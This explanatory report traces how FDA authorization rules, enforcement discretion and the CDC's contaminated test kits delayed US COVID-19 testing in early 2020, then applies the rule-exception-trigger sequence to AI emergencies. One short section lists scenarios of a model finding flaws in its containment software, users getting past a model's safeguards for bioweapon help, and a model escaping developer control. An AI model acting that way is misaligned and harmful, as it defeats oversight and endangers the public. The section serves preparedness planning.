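# Peacetime rules that slowed emergency action in early 2020, and their counterparts in an AI emergency

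## The rules in force when the virus arrived

In the first weeks of 2020, governments responded to COVID-19 under laws and procedures written for ordinary times. In the United States, those rules determined which laboratories could test patients for the virus and which could report results to doctors. There and elsewhere, rules also determined how fast a ministry could buy masks or hire staff. Officials eventually relaxed many of them. People still disagree about how much of the early delay came from the rules and how much from faulty products, scarce supplies or slow decisions. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a sudden advance could require a government to act faster than its procedures allow.

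### How an emergency exception works

A standing rule is a law, regulation or procedure that applies by default and stays in force in an emergency unless someone lifts it. Legislators often write an emergency exception with a lighter requirement beside the rule. The exception takes effect only when a named official makes a formal decision, called the trigger. Delays can therefore occur because the rule requires too much, because the exception still requires a good deal, or because the official acts late.

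In the United States, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads the federal health department (HHS), has the power to trigger the emergency rules for medical tests. Two HHS agencies share responsibility for those tests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and usually makes the country's first test for a new pathogen. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical products companies may sell and regulates diagnostic tests as medical devices. Public health laboratories, which belong to state and local governments, test for disease and work with the CDC, which sent them its first COVID-19 test kits.

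Under the standing rule, the FDA must approve or clear a medical device, including a test, before anyone markets it. *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes both routes. Approval is stricter and requires the maker to supply evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For clearance, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market.

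The exception is the emergency use authorization (EUA), which has existed since 2004 and lets FDA permit the use of an unapproved medical product in a declared emergency, on less evidence than full approval needs. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, lists the criteria. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. FDA officials told GAO that a commercial manufacturer's EUA request runs to between 100 and 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval of a test.

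Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which contains the exception, also specifies who can invoke it. HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020) sets out the steps. A cabinet secretary must first determine that a qualifying threat exists. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do this for a heightened risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or for a material threat to national security; the Secretary of Defense, for a military emergency; and the HHS Secretary, for a public health emergency or "a significant potential" for one. The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a class of products, such as tests for a particular virus. The FDA may authorize an individual test only after that declaration.

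This declaration was separate from the better-known one that came before it. On 31 January 2020 the Secretary, Alex Azar, determined under section 319 of a different statute, the Public Health Service Act, that a public health emergency had existed since 27 January (HHS, 2020). That decision did not allow the FDA to authorize anything. The determination and declaration that did came on 4 February. Since a 2013 amendment, the Secretary has not needed a section 319 determination before using section 564, so Azar could have opened the exception in January on the basis of a potential emergency alone.

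An earlier declaration probably would not have brought the CDC's test forward by much. The CDC completed its application on 3 February, and the FDA authorized the test the next day, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Waiting for the declaration therefore delayed this one test by a day at most.

Ending an exception also takes a separate decision. When HHS (2023) amended the 2020 determination in March 2023, the declarations for tests, protective equipment, drugs and vaccines would remain in effect until the Secretary terminated them under section 564.

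An agency can also relax a rule without a statutory exception, through enforcement discretion. This means choosing not to enforce a requirement that the agency says it has the power to enforce. On 29 February 2020, the FDA did this for some COVID-19 tests. The requirement to obtain an EUA remained, but the FDA said it would not object if certain laboratories began testing before they had one. This route is quick because it needs no declaration, but without one, nothing fixes when it should start or stop. When GAO reported in May 2022, the FDA had no policy on when to begin or end such discretion in a future emergency.

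### From the genome to the pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the Chinese authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. On 10 January 2020 Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the virus's genome online on behalf of a consortium led by Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), gave laboratories everywhere the sequence they needed to design a PCR test.

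A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test detects a virus by its genetic material. The laboratory converts any viral RNA in a patient's swab into DNA and adds primers, short pieces of DNA that attach only to chosen stretches of the virus's genome. Repeated heating and cooling copies those stretches until a fluorescent marker can show them, which happens only if the virus is present.

Since the primers follow from the sequence, a laboratory can design such a test without having the virus. *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (Corman, Landt et al., 2020) presented a design on 23 January, 13 days after the genome was published. Validating a test is harder, because the developer has to check it against samples with and without the virus. Clinical samples were scarce outside China, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that even the CDC could not obtain one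 until it identified a case in the United States.

The CDC confirmed that case on 20 January, in a traveller who had returned from Wuhan to Washington State. Its press release the next day, *First Travel-related Case of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Detected in United States* (2020), said it was unclear how easily the virus spread between people. By 4 February, the day of the declaration for tests, the CDC had confirmed 11 infections in five states with its own PCR test. *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance* reports that nine were in travellers from Wuhan and two in their close contacts.

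The CDC began shipping its newly authorized test to public health laboratories on 6 February, and many of them soon found that the kits did not work properly. The FDA authorized no other test until 29 February, when it gave an EUA to the New York State Department of Health and announced its enforcement discretion policy. *In bid to rapidly expand coronavirus testing, U.S. agency abruptly changes rules* (Cohen, 2020) described the announcement as a dramatic shift that followed severe criticism of American testing.

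The new policy covered laboratories that held CLIA certification for high-complexity work. CLIA, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, requires a laboratory to hold a federal certificate before it reports results used in a patient's care. A qualifying laboratory could validate its own test, notify the FDA and start testing, provided that it submitted a full EUA request within 15 business days. Every American decision described here had taken effect by the time the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March, and none of the triggers in section 564 depends on whether the WHO calls an outbreak a pandemic.

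The policy of 29 February came 50 days after the genome was published, and the declaration of 4 February fell halfway between the two. For the first ten days, the CDC had no patient sample to check a test against. For the last 25, the emergency exception was available, and the FDA authorized one test under it.

### What 25 days can do

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, doubling in a roughly constant time. If the doubling time is *d* days, infections multiply by 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* days. Over the 25 days from 4 to 29 February, they would grow 32-fold with a doubling time of five days and about 320-fold with a doubling time of three days.

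Both figures are within the range epidemiologists were finding at the time. Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues (2020), in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, collected 11 early studies whose estimates of the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 7.4 days. For the United States, *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* derives a doubling time of about three days from the rise in deaths during March. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, estimated 3.4 days for Washington State.

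| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 days | Slowest estimate in Biggerstaff and colleagues | 1.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 days | Worked example | 2.6-fold | 32-fold |
| 3.4 days | Washington State, Bedford and colleagues | 4.2-fold | about 160-fold |
| 3 days | Worked example | 5-fold | about 320-fold |
| 2.3 days | Fastest estimate in Biggerstaff and colleagues | 8.2-fold | about 1,900-fold |

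The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which nobody in February 2020 knew precisely, but even the slowest estimate gives a tenfold increase. The same calculation shows why it mattered that laboratories could start before filing their paperwork. Fifteen business days, an ordinary period in administrative law, is three weeks. If cases double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time.

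Washington State is a real example from almost the same dates. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 virus genomes from the state and found that 384 of them, or 84 percent, belonged to one closely related family. They dated its common ancestor to about 2 February, with a credible range from 22 January to 10 February, and estimated its growth rate from the pattern of branching. Nobody detected a case in a person without a travel link until 28 February, when the family had been circulating for three to six weeks. By 25 March the state had reported 2,580 cases and 132 deaths.

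CDC's testing criteria helped hide the outbreak, as did the shortage of authorized tests. Until 27 February, CDC guidance gave priority for testing to people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known case, so even a laboratory with a working test would have had little reason to test anyone else. Bedford and colleagues add that many infections may have been mild or without symptoms.

The calculation illustrates how much delay could matter, but it does not estimate how many people died because of it. A test prevents infections only if someone acts on the result, by isolating the patient, tracing contacts or closing a venue, and American officials might have done those things well or badly. Laboratories would have needed time to build up capacity under any rules. Growth also slows once people change their behaviour, so a multiple for February does not apply to April. An estimate of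 deaths would need assumptions on each of these points, which cannot be drawn from the dates alone.

### AI capability emergencies

An AI capability emergency is a sudden advance in what AI systems can do that may call for government assessment or action within days or weeks. For example, a developer might find that an unreleased model can discover serious flaws in the software meant to contain it, or users might bypass a public model's safeguards and get its help with a biological weapon. Wasil, Smith and colleagues use scenarios of both kinds in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) to test how well the US government could detect and respond to such threats.

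People planning for AI emergencies look to 2020 because both involve a threat of uncertain size that appears suddenly, evidence that arrives piecemeal, and officials who have to work with the powers they already hold. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create them from scratch. The EUA, for example, had been law for 16 years before COVID-19. Prior planning can also prepare a government for the wrong event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed to anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. This has led to interest in contingency plans for AI that would let a government act quickly, which *Prepared, Not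 Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, recommends.

Some planners who compare the pandemic with an AI emergency also describe the limits of the comparison. Akash Wasil, in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, notes that scientists understand biological agents far better than they understand frontier AI systems, and that many of the most worrying risks concern systems that do not exist yet. The threats are also more varied, from terrorists misusing a model to a model escaping its developer's control. There is no agreed equivalent of a doubling time for the harm an AI system might do, so the calculations of February 2020 cannot be applied to AI. The legal sequence of rule, exception and trigger still applies, because it does not depend on the kind of emergency.

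## The FDA's authorization requirement for laboratory-made tests

Congress created the emergency use authorization (EUA) so that patients could get new medical products sooner in an emergency. The EUA initially added a requirement for laboratories that make their own tests. These laboratories rarely needed the FDA's permission to use their tests in ordinary times, but in February 2020 the FDA expected them to obtain an EUA before reporting COVID-19 results to doctors.

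### Why an emergency meant more review

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that one laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The FDA classes these tests as medical devices, so it reads the law as requiring approval or clearance for them. But for decades it chose not to enforce that requirement for most such tests. According to GAO, they were traditionally fairly simple and had limited availability, and the FDA began to reconsider as some became more complex and available nationwide.

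Laboratories still had to comply with CLIA despite the FDA's restraint. According to Moran, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Modifying laboratory testing via home brew during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a certified laboratory must check a test's accuracy, its precision and the range of values it can report before reporting a patient's result. For a test of its own design, it must also check the smallest amount of the target the test can detect and whether anything other than the target triggers it. The laboratory does these checks itself and can start testing when it has finished, without sending the data to the FDA.

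The declaration of 4 February let the FDA issue EUAs for COVID-19 tests. It did not require the agency to give up its usual leniency toward laboratory-developed tests, but the FDA decided that those for the new virus would need an EUA too. A hospital could introduce its own test for a familiar virus after validating it under CLIA, but for COVID-19 it now had to submit its data to the FDA and wait for an answer. An EUA requires less evidence than full approval, which helped manufacturers who would otherwise have needed approval or clearance. Hospital and university laboratories had not been seeking either, so the EUA was an added requirement for them.

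FDA officials told GAO that they made this choice because poorly performing tests can undermine the response to an emergency, and for consistency with six earlier emergencies, including the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and Zika, in which they said the FDA had expected EUAs for laboratory-developed tests. But Gibbs and Javitt write in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System* that the FDA exercised enforcement discretion for laboratories' H1N1 tests in 2009, and they cite research crediting those tests with much of the extra capacity. Neither account is conclusive, since GAO reports what officials told it and Gibbs and Javitt rely on a trade-press article. Both could be right if the FDA expected EUAs in 2009 but did not pursue laboratories that lacked them.

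### What an application needed

Two of the four statutory criteria for an EUA were easy to meet in February 2020 because COVID-19 was serious or life-threatening and no approved test existed. The CDC's test was authorized but not approved, so it did not prevent other tests from getting EUAs. For the other two criteria, applicants had to supply evidence that their test may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

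For a diagnostic test, that evidence is validation data. In its application templates, the FDA recommended one study of the smallest amount of virus the test could measure and another of whether the test reacted to other organisms. It also recommended at least 30 clinical samples presumed positive and 30 negative, according to GAO. For molecular tests run in a laboratory, the FDA looked for tests that correctly identified at least 95 percent of infected people (sensitivity) and correctly cleared at least 98 percent of uninfected people (specificity).

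A perfect score on 30 positive samples is good evidence that a test catches more than 90 percent of infections, but weak evidence that it catches more than 95 percent. A test that catches 90 percent would get all 30 right about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the power 30), and one that catches 95 percent would do so about 21 percent of the time.

Developers had difficulty getting the samples. The country had only 11 confirmed infections by 4 February, so American patients could hardly have supplied even one developer with 30 positive samples. Developers could instead make "contrived" samples by adding viral material to human specimens, but that material was also scarce. GAO reports that a federal repository listed live virus from about 6 February and the University of Texas Medical Branch from about 18 February. Only laboratories with Biosafety Level 3 facilities could handle live virus, and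 most developers lack such facilities. The suppliers had produced non-infectious material by late February, and the FDA supported giving it first to developers whose tests ran on equipment the agency had already cleared.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that most developers had limited access to usable validation material until mid- to late March. In its survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to obtain the material (77 percent) said that getting it was challenging or somewhat challenging.

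That survey was part of a review of the FDA's work on test EUAs between January and May 2020. The inspector general's staff also examined FDA documents and interviewed 11 FDA staff members and four test developers. They sent the questionnaire to all 967 email addresses in the FDA's log of developers who had contacted it about a COVID-19 test, and 237 developers replied. Some developers appeared in the log several times, so the true response rate is unknown, and the Office cautions that the answers represent only the developers who replied. It also did not independently verify the data the FDA provided. The log contains only developers who approached the FDA, which limits what the survey can show about delay, since a laboratory that looked at the requirement and gave up would not have received the questionnaire.

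Experience with the FDA seems to have helped considerably. Only 31 of the 237 respondents had requested an EUA for another product, and 67 had been through any FDA approval or clearance. Of those who had done both, 20 of 22 obtained an EUA for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 who had done neither. The experienced group was small and may also have been better equipped, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, hospital and university laboratories were the least likely to have this experience, because the FDA had mostly left them alone.

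The FDA reviewed requests quickly at this stage. It had authorized the CDC's test in a day, and GAO reports that in March 2020 it took an average of three days to decide on a request. (By December 2021, after nearly 3,400 requests, the average was 65 days.) In February, laboratories spent most of the authorization process understanding the requirement, finding material and compiling the data.

### One laboratory's February

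Keith Jerome and Alex Greninger, the directors of the virology laboratory at the University of Washington in Seattle, decided to prepare a test after early reports of pneumonia in China, and development began in mid-January. Moran and colleagues, who include Greninger, write that the nationwide lack of positive control material safe enough for an ordinary laboratory "seriously hampered" the laboratory's efforts to obtain authorization. The university also lobbied Congress to let clinical laboratories use their own tests under CLIA before the FDA had authorized them.

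KFF Health News' *How Intrepid Lab Sleuths Ramped Up Tests As Coronavirus Closed In*, written in mid-March 2020, adds that Greninger pressed the FDA to relax the requirement, which prevented the laboratory from testing sick patients. Meanwhile, he and Jerome used a loophole to test samples taken for research at the university's hospitals, and one came back positive on 28 February.

The FDA relaxed its policy the next day, a Saturday. The laboratory finished its validation over the weekend and was running tests around the clock within two days. By 11 March it had run nearly 3,000 tests, nearly 270 of them positive, and Jerome expected to reach 2,000 to 2,500 a day soon. According to Moran and colleagues, the department spent about $30 million in March and April, initially from its own reserves.

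For this laboratory, the authorization requirement may have added only a few days to the delay caused by missing samples. By its own account, the laboratory obtained positive control material only when infected patients appeared in Seattle in the last week of February. It would have needed such material to validate the test under CLIA even if the FDA had asked for nothing. At the growth rate that Bedford and colleagues estimated for Washington State, a few days was still enough for infections to double.

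### The public health laboratories' letter

Public health laboratories had a stronger reason to want their own tests, because many could not use the faulty kits the CDC had sent. On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA Commissioner, Stephen Hahn, asking him to let some of its members immediately use tests they had developed themselves. Hahn replied on 26 February. According to Gibbs and Javitt, the FDA declined and maintained that every laboratory-developed test for the virus had to go through the EUA process. On 29 February the FDA announced the first of its notification policies, the waiver that let qualified laboratories notify the agency and start testing before they had an EUA.

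The FDA's defence rests largely on the fact that laboratories could have applied for an EUA at any time after 4 February. Officials told GAO that the agency announced on its website on 27 January that a template was available on request, and had shared it with more than 100 developers by the end of February. They also said that no developer except the CDC had submitted a clinical validation dataset before then, which would mean the FDA had no backlog of complete applications.

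The HHS Office of Inspector General found, however, that many laboratories did not know they could apply. The FDA realized this only when it received the association's letter and others like it, because it normally dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that used authorized tests. It had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC's kits, but on 21 February the CDC told it that only seven were. Gibbs and Javitt add that the FDA issued no public guidance on EUAs for COVID-19 tests until 29 February. The notice of 27 January qualifies this criticism, but laboratories could ask for a template only if they knew they needed one.

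The FDA also reduced the paperwork. During February it began accepting applications by email instead of requiring hard copies, and it later cut the template for molecular tests from 30 pages to nine. On 29 February it posted a template on its website, recommended fewer patient samples and allowed more contrived ones. One developer told the inspector general's staff that before that date the obstacles had been too great for it to apply.

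Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week of the new policy. The total reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. The low initial count suggests that few laboratories were holding finished tests and waiting for permission. That may be because the requirement had discouraged them from starting work in January, as Gibbs and Javitt say it did, but the count alone can't confirm this. Even the May total is small compared with the roughly 34,000 laboratories whose CLIA certificates might have allowed work of this complexity, according to GAO. Many of those had no need to develop a test once they could buy one, and others lacked the staff.

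By 16 March the FDA had extended the same approach to manufacturers, antibody tests and state governments.

| Date in 2020 | Who could use the policy | Conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February | Laboratories certified for high-complexity work, for diagnostic tests of their own | Validate, notify the FDA, request an EUA within 15 business days | 245 laboratories by 11 May |
| 16 March | Commercial makers of diagnostic tests | Validate, notify the FDA, request an EUA within 15 business days | Few manufacturers used it |
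| 16 March | All developers of antibody tests | Validate, notify the FDA, include certain information with the test; no EUA needed | 164 commercial tests by the end of April |
| 16 March (New York: 12 March) | States willing to oversee laboratories' own tests | State notifies the FDA and authorizes its laboratories | Eight states and Puerto Rico signed up |
| 4 May | Commercial makers of antibody tests | Validate, notify the FDA, request an EUA within 10 business days | 167 tests removed by November |

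Commercial manufacturers mostly preferred to wait for an EUA, which brought benefits that a notification did not, including liability protection under a federal preparedness law. One manufacturer that started early told the inspector general's staff that insurers would not pay for its test because it had no EUA, although Congress had required them to cover tests whose developers intended to apply for one. Removing the legal barrier therefore did little for companies when insurers and customers still looked for FDA authorization.

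The state policy worked well for the University of Washington. Washington State gained the authority on 17 March and answered the laboratory's questions within about 24 hours, which helped when supplies ran short and the laboratory had to revalidate its test with different materials. Moran and colleagues note that Washington and New York already ran their own CLIA programmes and had the staff to do this. Most states did not, which may be why so few adopted the policy. Six of the eight states that adopted it had authorized laboratories by April 2021, and all six used the FDA's guidance to design their reviews.

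### What unreviewed tests cost

Under the notification policies, tests of unknown quality came into use, and some were poor. Of the seven laboratories that came forward in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later analysed the first 125 EUA requests from laboratories and found such problems in 82, about two-thirds.

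The 82 tests did not necessarily give wrong results. Gibbs and Javitt argue that a "design or validation problem" can mean a missing document or an unclear description, and that their clients often resolved reviewers' questions without changing the test. Their firm represents companies the FDA regulates, and they cannot disclose details of those cases, but GAO also reports that the FDA worked with laboratories to correct the problems and in the end refused only several of the requests. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the effect on public health was unclear. The analysis does show that FDA review found defects that laboratories' own validation had missed, and that patients could have received results from those tests for weeks or months beforehand.

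Antibody tests are a clearer case. They look in the blood for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. On 16 March the FDA decided not to require EUAs for them, because it thought their main use was research into how far the virus had spread and it wanted to save its reviewers' time for diagnostic tests. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under the policy, and by early May only 12 antibody tests had been through EUA review. Some of the tests on the market performed badly. Others came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them, and people were using or considering them for purposes well beyond research.

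False positives in antibody tests matter more when few people have had the disease. Suppose 5 percent of a population has been infected, and a test correctly identifies 95 percent of those people and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people tested, it will give about 48 true positives and 48 false ones. Half of the people told they have antibodies will not have them, and they may take risks because they believe they are immune.

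In April the FDA warned health care providers not to use antibody tests for diagnosis, and it arranged for the National Cancer Institute to check the performance of commercial tests. An FDA official told the inspector general's staff that the agency knew of no earlier case in which the government had formally tested diagnostic products and used the results for regulatory decisions. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for antibody tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

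The FDA reversed its policy on 4 May, seven weeks after adopting it. Manufacturers, including those with tests already on the market, now had to request an EUA within 10 business days or stop distributing their tests. Laboratories that made their own antibody tests remained exempt. By November the FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of permitted tests, and GAO counted 268 commercial tests removed by July 2021. FDA officials have since called the March policy "flawed" and cite it as evidence that EUA review is important. *Easing Medical Device Regulatory Oversight* (2021), a student note in a law journal, argues that the habit of relaxing rules first and fixing problems later threatened the FDA's credibility.

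The antibody episode is weaker evidence against the waiver of 29 February, however. That waiver applied to certified laboratories that used tests on their own premises, and it required an application within three weeks, whereas the March policy let any commercial manufacturer sell tests without an application. The volume of bad antibody tests shows what can happen when a regulator drops review for products on general sale, but it is less informative about letting experienced laboratories begin testing before their review is complete.

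Even the narrower waivers were hard to end. GAO found that by 30 September 2021 the FDA had authorized 412 COVID-19 tests and was tolerating another 370 it had not reviewed, 285 of them from laboratories. Officials said that in the autumn of 2020, when nearly 300 tests had EUAs, they began to think the policy's risks outweighed its benefits, but the FDA did not start to phase it out until 15 November 2021. By then, 65 percent of the commercial diagnostic tests on its notification list had been there for at least a year.

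The FDA also knew little about how these tests were used or how well they worked. It did not track whether anyone was using them, and it had received only five reports of problems with them by September 2021, compared with more than 18,000 for all COVID-19 tests by the end of that year. Officials attributed the low number to low use. GAO suggested it might also be low because the FDA had never clearly told the developers of unauthorized tests that they had to report problems.

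### Did the FDA have the power?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the FDA could require laboratories to obtain EUAs. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (August 2020) noted that people had long debated the agency's jurisdiction over laboratory-developed tests but that no one had yet challenged it in court.

The central disagreement is whether a laboratory-made test is a product or a service. The FDA holds that a test is a medical device whoever makes it, so a laboratory can lawfully use a test without approval or clearance only under an EUA. Evans and Clayton (2020) argue in *Deadly Delay* that section 564 gives the FDA no such authority over laboratory-made tests. The section lets the FDA authorize "products", meaning drugs, devices and biological products. It mentions laboratory work only where it allows the FDA to categorize the complexity of an examination or procedure associated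 with a device. Evans and Clayton infer that Congress distinguished products from laboratory services and gave the agency no new power over clinical laboratory services.

A separate objection is that the FDA set out its expectations in guidance documents, which do not normally have the force of law, without the public notice and comment that a binding regulation requires. In June 2020 the HHS general counsel, Robert Charrow, concluded in a memorandum that the FDA's approach to laboratory-developed tests was inconsistent with the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. Evans and Clayton observe that many laboratories nevertheless treated the guidance as binding. The legal argument therefore had little effect in February, when a laboratory that doubted the FDA's authority would have had to risk a dispute with the agency to find out whether it was right.

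Gibbs and Javitt point out that even if the FDA had the power to require authorization, it could have declined to use it, as it usually did for these tests and as it eventually did in its waiver of 29 February. The delay was therefore due more to the agency's policy than to the law. The FDA could have adopted that waiver on 4 February without action by Congress or the Secretary.

On 19 August 2020 HHS announced that the FDA would not require review of laboratory-developed tests, including those for COVID-19, unless it first made a formal regulation. Laboratories could still apply voluntarily, and some wanted to, because of the liability protection and because customers asked for authorized tests. In October the FDA said that it would no longer review their applications. HHS ordered it to resume in November, and by September 2021 the FDA had declined to review 230 requests for laboratory-developed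 tests. Two laboratory associations told GAO that the refusal had caused confusion over insurance coverage and liability. HHS withdrew the August policy in November 2021, and the FDA again expected these tests to have an EUA before use. In 2024 the FDA issued a formal rule claiming authority over laboratory-developed tests, but a federal court struck it down.

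## The CDC's faulty kits and reliance on one test

The authorization requirement would have mattered less if the only test authorized before 29 February had worked. For most of February, the majority of the public health laboratories that tried the CDC's test could not use it. Regulation did not cause the CDC to ship a faulty test, but it was one reason the country had no other test to use in the meantime.

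### What was in the kit

The CDC's test looked for three stretches, called N1, N2 and N3, of a single viral gene. For each stretch, the kit contained a vial with two primers and a probe. A probe is a short piece of DNA that carries a fluorescent dye and a molecule that suppresses its glow. It attaches to the stretch between the primers, and the dye lights up when the copying enzyme breaks the probe apart. A stretch counted as detected if the signal crossed a set threshold within 40 cycles of heating and cooling.

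*US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* (Lu, Whitaker and colleagues, 2020) explains the test's design. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 matched SARS-like coronaviruses in general, because only one genome of the new virus was public and the designers wanted the test to keep working if the virus mutated. A fourth vial detected a human gene, to confirm that the swab had picked up enough material from the patient. The kit also held a positive control, synthetic material containing all the targets, which should always give a signal. As a negative control, laboratories ran the same chemicals with purified water, which should give no signal.

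A specimen was positive only if all three viral targets gave a signal, and negative only if none did. If one or two did, the result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test and, if the result did not change, contact the CDC about sending the specimen to Atlanta. In many of the kits, one of the targets, N3, gave a signal even in plain water. A specimen from an uninfected person would have shown N3 alone, and the laboratory could not have reported it as negative. The instructions also let laboratories interpret a run only when every control gave the expected result, so a signal from water invalidated the whole run.

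Laboratories found the fault because a standing rule required them to verify the test's performance before using it on patients. Two lawyers with scientific training investigated the failure for the health department, and the HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020) reports no evidence that the suspected contamination gave any patient a false result.

### Three laboratories and a deadline

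Three CDC laboratories made the kits. The respiratory virus laboratory designed the test, checked its quality and prepared the EUA application. The core laboratory, which makes chemicals to order for the rest of the agency, produced the primers and probes. A packaging laboratory put them into vials, dried and labelled them, and assembled the kits.

The CDC's respiratory virus laboratory was poorly prepared to manufacture test kits. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that before the pandemic the laboratory had two or three scientists, a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and no written procedures for making the kits. On 15 January its head, Stephen Lindstrom, said he needed about 20 more people, but he got about 13, some of them part-time. He had previously run the CDC's influenza test team, which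 produced a successful H1N1 test in 2009, but that team had staff for every stage of manufacturing.

The laboratory also had no virus to test its chemicals against, so it needed synthetic copies of the viral targets, called templates. European laboratories had the same problem in January. *Laboratory readiness and response for novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) in expert laboratories*, a survey covering 30 countries, found that a lack of positive control material was among the three main obstacles. An outside company would have taken up to 10 days to supply templates, according to the HHS lawyers, so the respiratory virus laboratory asked the core laboratory to make them.

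The core laboratory would not normally have made templates and test chemicals at the same time in the same space, because a trace of template in the chemicals causes false positives. It first refused to do so, then agreed on the condition that it keep the two kinds of work strictly apart. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the lawyers' interview notes in 2021, reported that the CDC had taken the same shortcut with its test for the MERS coronavirus in 2012, and that the MERS test was initially contaminated.

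The core laboratory made the bulk chemicals for the kits between 23 and 27 January, and the respiratory virus laboratory received them on 28 January. The packaging laboratory assembled the kits on 1 February. That day it learned that they would go to the distribution centre on 2 February, although nobody had yet done the final quality checks.

### From authorization to a working kit

After the FDA authorized the test on 4 February, the CDC made kits available to 115 laboratories, including military ones. According to CNN (2020), the CDC had planned to send American laboratories about 200 kits, each with enough material to test 700 to 800 patient samples. If the kits had worked, they could have tested roughly 140,000 to 160,000 samples.

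By 8 February the director of New York City's public health laboratory, Jennifer Rakeman, was getting panicked emails from colleagues whose kits had failed. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2022 review of the FDA, the CDC told the FDA on 10 February that 10 public health laboratories were reporting problems with N3, and two days later the number was 26. On 15 February the CDC also reported problems with N1, which it later said affected six laboratories.

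Other counts differ but also show that most kits failed. Lindstrom told the HHS lawyers that N3 had failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried to verify it, according to BuzzFeed News. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC's early coronavirus test kits were likely contaminated, federal review confirms* gives The Washington Post's count of 24 of the first 26. On 21 February the CDC assured the FDA that its own laboratories in Atlanta and the seven public health laboratories then using the test were meeting the country's needs.

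Those needs looked small partly because the CDC's criteria allowed so few people to be tested. Between 18 January and 27 February the agency tested 998 people with suspected infections, or about 24 a day. One patient in California, the first in the United States reported to have caught the virus in the community, had to wait days for a test. BuzzFeed News' *New York Is Making Its Own Coronavirus Test* reports the hospital's explanation that neither the county nor the state laboratory could run the test, and that her symptoms did not at first meet the federal criteria. Working kits would have removed only the first obstacle.

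The faulty kits had a clearer effect on surveillance. On 14 February the CDC announced that public health laboratories in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle would look for the virus through their existing influenza surveillance, which could have found infections in people with no link to travel. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that the flawed kits had stalled the plan. The Seattle outbreak that Bedford and colleagues later reconstructed had been growing since about the beginning of February.

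Most laboratories already had what they needed for a working test, since none reported a problem with N2 and few did with N1. But an EUA requires laboratories to follow a test's authorized labelling, so they could not leave out N3 on their own. The CDC began considering changes to the authorization on 15 February. On 26 February, after the CDC supplied data showing that the results would not be worse, the FDA allowed laboratories to drop N3. Lu and colleagues later analysed 2,437 specimens and found that without N3, every positive and negative result stayed the same and one inconclusive result became negative.

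The authorization rule therefore prolonged a failure it had not caused, though it is harder to say by how much. The FDA had reviewers on standby through the weekends, and on 21 February the CDC had still not confirmed what was wrong with the kits. If the design was faulty, the CDC would have needed authorization for a new test. After the change, laboratories in California and about three dozen elsewhere could prepare to start testing.

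Meanwhile, at the FDA's suggestion, the CDC added two contractors to its EUA. They released more than 1 million tests in the first week of March, more than 5 million in the second and more than 10 million in the third.

### Contamination or design

Investigators agree that N1 was contaminated. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, CDC scientists Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran chemicals from a distributed kit with water and compared them with a reference batch that the CDC had made earlier. N1 gave a false signal in 2 percent of the reactions with the kit and in none with the reference batch. The scientists sequenced the reaction products and found fragments with four single-letter differences from the virus. A template the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits had the same differences, so the template had contaminated N1.

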